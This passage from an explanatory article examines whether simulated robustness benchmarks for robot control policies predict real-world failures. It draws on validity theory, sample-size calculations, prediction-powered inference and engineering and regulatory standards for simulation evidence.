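| Widened automatically, small | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Widened automatically, medium | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Widened automatically, large | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Widened automatically, extra large | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Widened automatically, largest | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The fairest test of training compares the new policy trained on manually chosen ranges with the "large" policy trained on automatic ones. Both trained for the same time with the same settings apart from the ranges. The wider automatic ranges raised the score on hardware from 2.7 to 13.3, a difference nearly three times its standard error, so more varied artificial disturbances clearly helped in this case.

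The table is less encouraging as a test of whether simulated scores predict real ones. Across the seven policies, the rank correlation between the two is 0.75. The five automatic policies rank in the same order in the simulator and on the hand, but they are versions of one method at very different levels of skill, and three are snapshots from the same training run. The new policy with manual ranges came third in the simulator and sixth on the hand. Leaving it out raises the rank correlation to 0.94.

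That policy had an advantage in the simulator because it was tested on the same manually chosen ranges it had trained on. Its high score showed that it had learned those disturbances well, but the real hand evidently encountered different ones. Chen and colleagues' humanoid comparison was similarly uneven.

By contrast, research on photographs shows that a disturbance can be useful in a test even if it is no use in training. Taori and colleagues found that accuracy under certain corruptions, such as changed brightness or blur, predicted robustness to new photographs better than average accuracy over all corruptions did. Yet models trained on those same corruptions gained little of that robustness.

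A more recent paper, *LoComposition* (2026), compared two variants of a walking policy for the Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot. One variant also learned to save energy. The variant without energy saving reached harder terrain in simulation but did worse on the real robot. In the real-world tests, each variant had five trials on each course, and any human intervention counted as a failure.

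| Real course | Without energy saving | With energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Platforms of 10 and 20 cm, then a ramp down | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Ramp up, then a 10 cm platform | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Five trials are very few, but the result on the second course is unlikely to be luck. If the two variants were equally good, the energy-saving one would get all four successes about 1 time in 42. Violations of the robot's operating limits may explain the difference. On that course, the violation rate was 14% without energy saving and 1.2% with it, while both rates were below 1% on flat ground. If the simulator let the robot exceed those limits with little penalty, training on harder simulated terrain would have reinforced this behavior, which then failed on the real robot.

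## What validity evidence would be needed

Designers of school and psychological tests have long studied validity, which is whether a score supports a conclusion about anything outside the test. Messick (1995) argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a property of how a test's scores are interpreted and used, rather than of the test itself. A robustness score can therefore be good evidence that method A beats method B in a simulator without being evidence that A is safe to use in a chemical plant.

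Messick describes two ways in which a score can mislead. A test may leave out part of what it is supposed to measure, as a robustness benchmark without delays does. Or the score may depend on something irrelevant, which can make the test too easy or too hard. The Habitat Challenge was too easy in this sense because simulated robots could slide along walls, and a simulator test can be too hard for a camera-based policy that fails because the images look unfamiliar.

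Another framework, by the testing specialist Michael Kane, divides the path from a test to a decision into four inferences. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, explain it for simulators that test doctors and nurses, where examiners rarely care how well somebody treats a mannequin for its own sake. For a walking robot, the four inferences would be:

1. Scoring: the number recorded for each run reflects what matters in that run, such as whether the robot fell.
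2. Generalization: the average over the tested conditions reflects how the policy would do across all the simulated disturbances that the benchmark is meant to represent.
3. Extrapolation: a policy that does well under simulated disturbances also does well on the real robot.
4. Decision: that level of real performance is good enough to release the software.

Extra training runs and test episodes help only with generalization from the sampled runs to the benchmark as a whole. Cook and Hatala recommend listing the assumptions behind a test and checking the most doubtful ones first. For robustness benchmarks, those are the assumptions behind extrapolation from the simulator to the real world. Even if all of these assumptions hold, a decision based on the test can still be a bad one. Cook and Hatala give the example of the PSA blood test, which is reliable and strongly associated with prostate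 cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because it leads to needless biopsies and treating the cancers it finds often doesn't help the patient.

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond the measurement. AI benchmarks often come with little such evidence. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that only 16% of these papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a little under half gave no argument or data to show that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

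### Five requirements

A robustness benchmark would need to meet five requirements before a buyer could treat its score as evidence about deployment.

The benchmark should cover the disturbances that the machine encounters in use, weighted by the harm they do. Suppose a fleet of robots logs 150 network delays, 40 bumps and 10 slips, and slips cause 8 of the 10 falls. A benchmark made of delays and bumps would cover 95% of the disturbances but only 20% of the falls. Messick similarly argues that exams should sample tasks by their importance in the job.

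Researchers should tie the severity of simulated disturbances to measurements from the real machine, either by fitting the disturbances to its logs or by reporting how often the disturbances it encounters exceed each level of a standard scale.

Simulated and real tests should also agree on which policies are better and on which disturbances hurt each policy most. To support a safety claim, they must agree on how much each disturbance hurts the policy as well, because these rankings don't measure that.

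The score should predict later failures in ordinary use. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish predictive validity, which concerns later outcomes, from concurrent validity, which is agreement with another trusted test under the same conditions. Paired trials with the same push or delay provide concurrent evidence at best, because an experimenter still chooses the disturbance.

Finally, the score should add to what the buyer already knows from undisturbed performance. If good policies do better everywhere, a robustness test may predict field results well and still be a waste of money. Psychologists look for discriminant evidence, which shows that a test doesn't merely duplicate a measure of something else. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this idea to 56 AI benchmarks.

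A partial correlation can test for this added value. Let F be a policy's performance in the field, S its simulated robustness score and N its undisturbed performance. The correlation between S and F after removing what N predicts about each is

r(SF, given N) = [r(SF) − r(SN) × r(NF)] / √[(1 − r(SN)²) × (1 − r(NF)²)]

Suppose the robustness score correlates at 0.8 with field performance, undisturbed performance correlates at 0.85 with field performance, and the two predictors correlate at 0.9 with each other. The partial correlation between the robustness score and field performance, controlling for undisturbed performance, is then (0.8 − 0.765)/0.23, or about 0.15. Undisturbed performance alone accounts for 72% of the variance in field performance, and adding the robustness score raises this to 73%. If the predictors correlated at 0.5 with each other instead, the partial correlation would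 be 0.82, and the two together would account for 91% of the variance.

### A study that could decide the matter

No published study meets all five requirements for reward-trained policies. One that did might run as follows.

1. Researchers choose four machines that fail in different ways, such as a walking robot, a small drone, a robot arm and a laboratory-scale chemical process.
2. For each machine, they train policies with rewards in a simulator, using many different methods. They keep 20 that perform about equally well on the undisturbed hardware, so that general skill can't explain much of what follows.
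3. They put each policy through two simulated tests. One is a standard benchmark with conventional severities, and the other uses disturbances fitted to logs from that machine. The logs come from other policies.
4. Before any disturbed hardware trial, they publish their predictions. These include the ranking of the policies, the most harmful disturbance for each, the loss that each disturbance will cause, and how often each policy will fail in ordinary use. They also state how accurate the predictions must be to count as a success.
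5. They apply matched disturbances to the real machines. Software adds the sensor noise, delays and altered commands, while weights, slippery plates and fans provide the physical disturbances. The order is random, and the operators don't know the policies' simulated scores.
6. The machines then go into ordinary use for several months. The researchers rotate the policies among machines and sites, so that no policy spends all its time on a dry floor, and log every failure.
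7. People who don't know the simulated scores classify the logged failures and note which disturbances nobody had programmed. The researchers then compare the results with the predictions.

Publishing the predictions before the results are known matters because it's easy to find a good match afterwards. Kadian and colleagues found one by tuning their simulator, and Khor and Weng did so by reweighting their scores.

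The results would favor the three views as follows:

| Result in ordinary use | View it favors |
|---|---|
| The standard benchmark predicts failures on nearly every machine, adds to undisturbed performance, and does about as well as the fitted test | Simulated disturbances are a good general proxy |
| The fitted test predicts failures on nearly every machine, and the standard benchmark does clearly worse | Disturbances need to be fitted to the target system |
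| Neither test adds to undisturbed performance, or each works on some machines and fails on others for no reason that anyone could have foreseen | A simulated score is no evidence until somebody checks it on the machine in question |

To show that the check the sceptic asks for is unnecessary, a test has to succeed on machines whose results were not used to design it. Success on a single machine would not be enough, because the sceptic would already accept the test for that machine once it had passed the check.

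A mixed result is quite likely. Both tests might accurately predict the damage from matched disturbances but still miss most failures in ordinary use. The simulators' physics would then be good enough, and the problem would be the choice of disturbances, which a company could address by collecting better logs. If the tests failed to predict even the matched trials, the company would need a better simulator.

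### How many policies and how many trials

Most hardware studies have used far fewer than twenty policies per machine, but correlations estimated from small groups of policies are very uncertain. Fisher's method gives an approximate 95% interval for a correlation r across n policies. It converts r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), and converts the two results back to correlations.

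For an observed correlation of 0.8, z is 1.10. With 5 policies, the margin on z is 1.39, so the interval for the correlation runs from about −0.28 to 0.99. With 20 policies, the margin is 0.48 and the interval is 0.55 to 0.92. In *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, the best simulator's Pearson correlation with reality averaged 0.785 over four types of disturbance, but with only five policies. The interval calculation also assumes that the policies are independent. Twenty snapshots from two training runs would provide much less information than 20 policies trained separately.

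Each policy also needs enough real-world trials. A measured success rate near one half has a standard error of √(0.25/n), which is 0.22 after 5 trials and 0.07 after 50. This error makes a simulator look less accurate than it is, especially when the policies perform similarly. Suppose the policies' true success rates have a standard deviation of 0.10. After 50 real trials each, even a perfect simulator's predictions would on average have a correlation of about 0.82 with the measured rates, because a third of the variance in those rates is noise. After 5 trials each, the correlation would be about 0.41.

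Comparing the fitted test with the standard one is harder still. Suppose their true correlations with field performance are 0.8 and 0.6, a gap of 0.41 on Fisher's z scale. With 20 policies on one machine, and if the errors in the two correlations were independent, the standard error of the gap would be 0.34, too large to tell the tests apart. Averaging over four machines halves the standard error to 0.17. Scoring the same policies with both tests usually reduces it further, because a sample of policies that happens to raise one correlation tends to raise the other.

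The matched trials would be slow but possible. Testing 20 policies under six conditions (five disturbances and the undisturbed machine), with 50 trials per policy in each condition, would take 6,000 trials per machine. At two minutes per trial, that is 200 hours per machine, or 800 hours for all four, not counting repairs.

### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

Simulated runs can reduce the number of real trials needed to estimate a policy's success rate, even when the simulator is biased. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, adapted a statistical method called prediction-powered inference for this purpose. They run the policy in n real situations and in simulated copies of the same situations, and then in N more simulated situations. In the simplest version, their estimate of real performance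 is

estimate = (mean of the N simulated scores) + (mean of real score minus simulated score over the n pairs)

Suppose that in 50 paired trials, a robot succeeds 30 times and its simulated copy 35 times. The two outcomes differ only in the 5 trials where the simulated robot succeeds and the real one fails, so the simulator overestimates the success rate by 10 percentage points. If the policy succeeds in 72% of another 5,000 simulated runs, the estimated real success rate is 62%.

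Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 pairs. Assume that the true success rates are 0.6 on the robot and 0.7 in the simulator, and that they disagree only where the simulator is optimistic. The difference is then −1 in a tenth of pairs and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. The variance of a single simulated result is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. The standard error of the estimate is

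√(0.09/50 + 0.21/5,000) = 0.043

The 50 real trials alone would give √(0.24/50), or 0.069. Matching the combined estimate without a simulator would take about 130 real trials.

The saving depends on the simulator failing in the same trials as the robot, not just at a similar rate. If the success rates were still 0.6 and 0.7 but the results were independent, the variance of the difference would be 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45. The standard error would rise to 0.095, so the simulator would make the estimate worse. When real and simulated scores vary equally, combining them helps only if their correlation across paired trials is above 0.5. This correlation is measured across situations for one policy, so a simulator that ranks policies well may not meet this condition.

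Badithela and colleagues tried the method on a real arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, but they tested it on the other objects too. With 60 objects in the paired trials, each tried from five positions, real and simulated scores correlated at 0.72, and the method reduced the hardware trials needed by over 25%. For π0, a general-purpose policy that they trained further on seven objects, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction just over 20%. These reductions are smaller than in the example above, partly because the team used wider intervals that have a strict guarantee for small samples.

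The correlation for π0 depended on one of the four starting positions, which was harder than the rest both in the simulator and in reality. When the team excluded it, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulator saved nothing. The simulator apparently identified the hard position but couldn't predict which objects the robot would drop at the easier ones. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same correction to delicate manipulation tasks.

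The method corrects the simulator only for conditions like those in the real trials. Suppose a simulator overstates a walking robot's success rate by 10 percentage points on dry floors and 50 points on wet ones, and a fifth of the floors in use are wet. If the simulated success rate is 70% overall, the true rate is 70 − (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50), or 52%. A team that ran all its real trials on dry floors would subtract 10 points and report 60%, with a small standard error that did not reflect the mistake.

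Badithela and colleagues' guarantee requires all the situations, real and simulated, to be random draws from the conditions of interest. Their experiment only approximates this, because they treated their 120 objects as the population of interest but took the extra simulated objects from a separate collection, after removing those unlike the real ones. A company could come closer to meeting the requirement by drawing its real trials at random from its robots' working hours, including shifts when the floor is wet.

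### What engineers and regulators already ask for

Engineers in other fields have written rules for using simulations as evidence, although not specifically for robustness benchmarks. NASA-STD-7009B, a standard for models and simulations (NASA, 2024), requires teams to record each simulation's intended use and the decisions its results will inform. They must also record acceptance criteria and the domain of validation, meaning the range of inputs for which the results compare well with reality or an accepted substitute.

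Few robustness benchmarks state the range of conditions over which their simulator was validated. A team might validate a walking simulator on dry floors with friction between 0.5 and 0.8, then test policies at 0.1. NASA's standard allows simulations to extrapolate beyond the domain of validation, but a team that kept the required records would know it was extrapolating. The standard also defines a simulation as correlated with a real system to the extent that both behave similarly after a particular change, such as a perturbation. To show correlation in this sense, a team would need to apply the same disturbance to the simulator and the real system and compare the results. NASA (2026) has since updated the standard's accompanying handbook with guidance on applying the standard to AI models.

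ASME V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for simulations of medical devices, bases the amount of evidence needed on risk, which depends on how much the simulation influences a decision and how much harm a wrong decision could do. NASA's assessment of criticality uses the same two factors. Under either standard, a simulated score would need little supporting evidence if it only helped a laboratory choose which of ten policies to try first on a padded floor, but a great deal if a company used it in place of hardware tests before sending robots into a chemical plant.

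The EU's Regulation 2022/1426 on automated driving, published on EUR-Lex, comes closest to the question of robustness. It allows manufacturers to use simulation as part of the evidence for approval, but they must first show that the simulation is credible. Several of its demands resemble the five requirements above:

- The scenarios used to validate the simulation must cover as much as possible of the conditions in which the manufacturer will test the vehicle virtually.
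- The manufacturer must identify the parameters that most affect the results and estimate the uncertainty in them.
- It must carry that uncertainty through to the final results and add safety margins where necessary.
- It must justify the difference that it tolerates between simulated and real results.

The regulation sets no minimum correlation. The manufacturer sets the threshold based on its own analysis of the simulation, and the approval authority checks the documents and may run physical tests. Not fixing a minimum is sensible, because a correlation of 0.8 could be enough for choosing between tire models but useless for estimating how often a car will hit a pedestrian. But it lets a company choose a threshold that its simulator already meets. Registering the threshold before the hardware trials would prevent this.

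*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for automated valet parking and left the rules on simulation unchanged. The approval authority sets the criteria for passing the new parking tests, so manufacturers have more freedom over how accurate their simulators are than over how their cars behave in those tests.

All these rules concern whether a simulation is accurate enough for its purpose. None of the quoted requirements covers whether a robustness score adds information beyond undisturbed performance, so a benchmark could satisfy an auditor even if its robustness scores gave a buyer no new information.

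### Failures too rare to count

The study described above can compare policies only on failures that happen often enough to measure. Suppose one policy falls once in 1,000 hours and another once in 2,000. If falls occur independently, researchers would need about 47,000 hours of walking per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Boston Dynamics' test fleet, which walks 2,000 hours a week, would need almost six months for each policy and nine years for 20. At that rate, a company that updated its software every three months would replace each version after about 26,000 hours, before the test was finished.

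If the two policies instead failed once in 10 hours and once in 20, the same comparison would take about 470 hours of testing per policy, and the fleet could test all 20 policies in five weeks. Researchers could therefore count more frequent events, such as stumbles or human interventions, instead of serious falls. This would make the study feasible, but researchers would also have to assume that policies that stumble less fall less. That might be wrong for a cautious policy that stumbles often but always recovers.

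For a known disturbance, researchers can avoid much of the waiting by measuring its frequency and its effect separately. Suppose logs show that a robot steps over a greasy edge once every 100 hours. If it falls in 5% of staged attempts at the same edge, it should fall there about once in 2,000 hours. A hundred staged attempts would take an afternoon or two and estimate the 5% with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be twice the estimate or less than half of it, but getting a similarly precise estimate from ordinary use would take thousands of hours.

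The calculation works only if the staged grease resembles the real grease, and it can't include a disturbance that nobody has recorded. Messick accepted that testers sometimes have to forgo evidence about later outcomes, such as when the sample is too small, and must then rely more on other evidence. For rare falls, that other evidence is staged trials, a well-checked simulator and an understanding of why the robot falls. The EU regulation also requires manufacturers to report safety-critical events without delay after approval, and to report every year on how their vehicles perform in the field. These reports can reveal disturbances that no test included.
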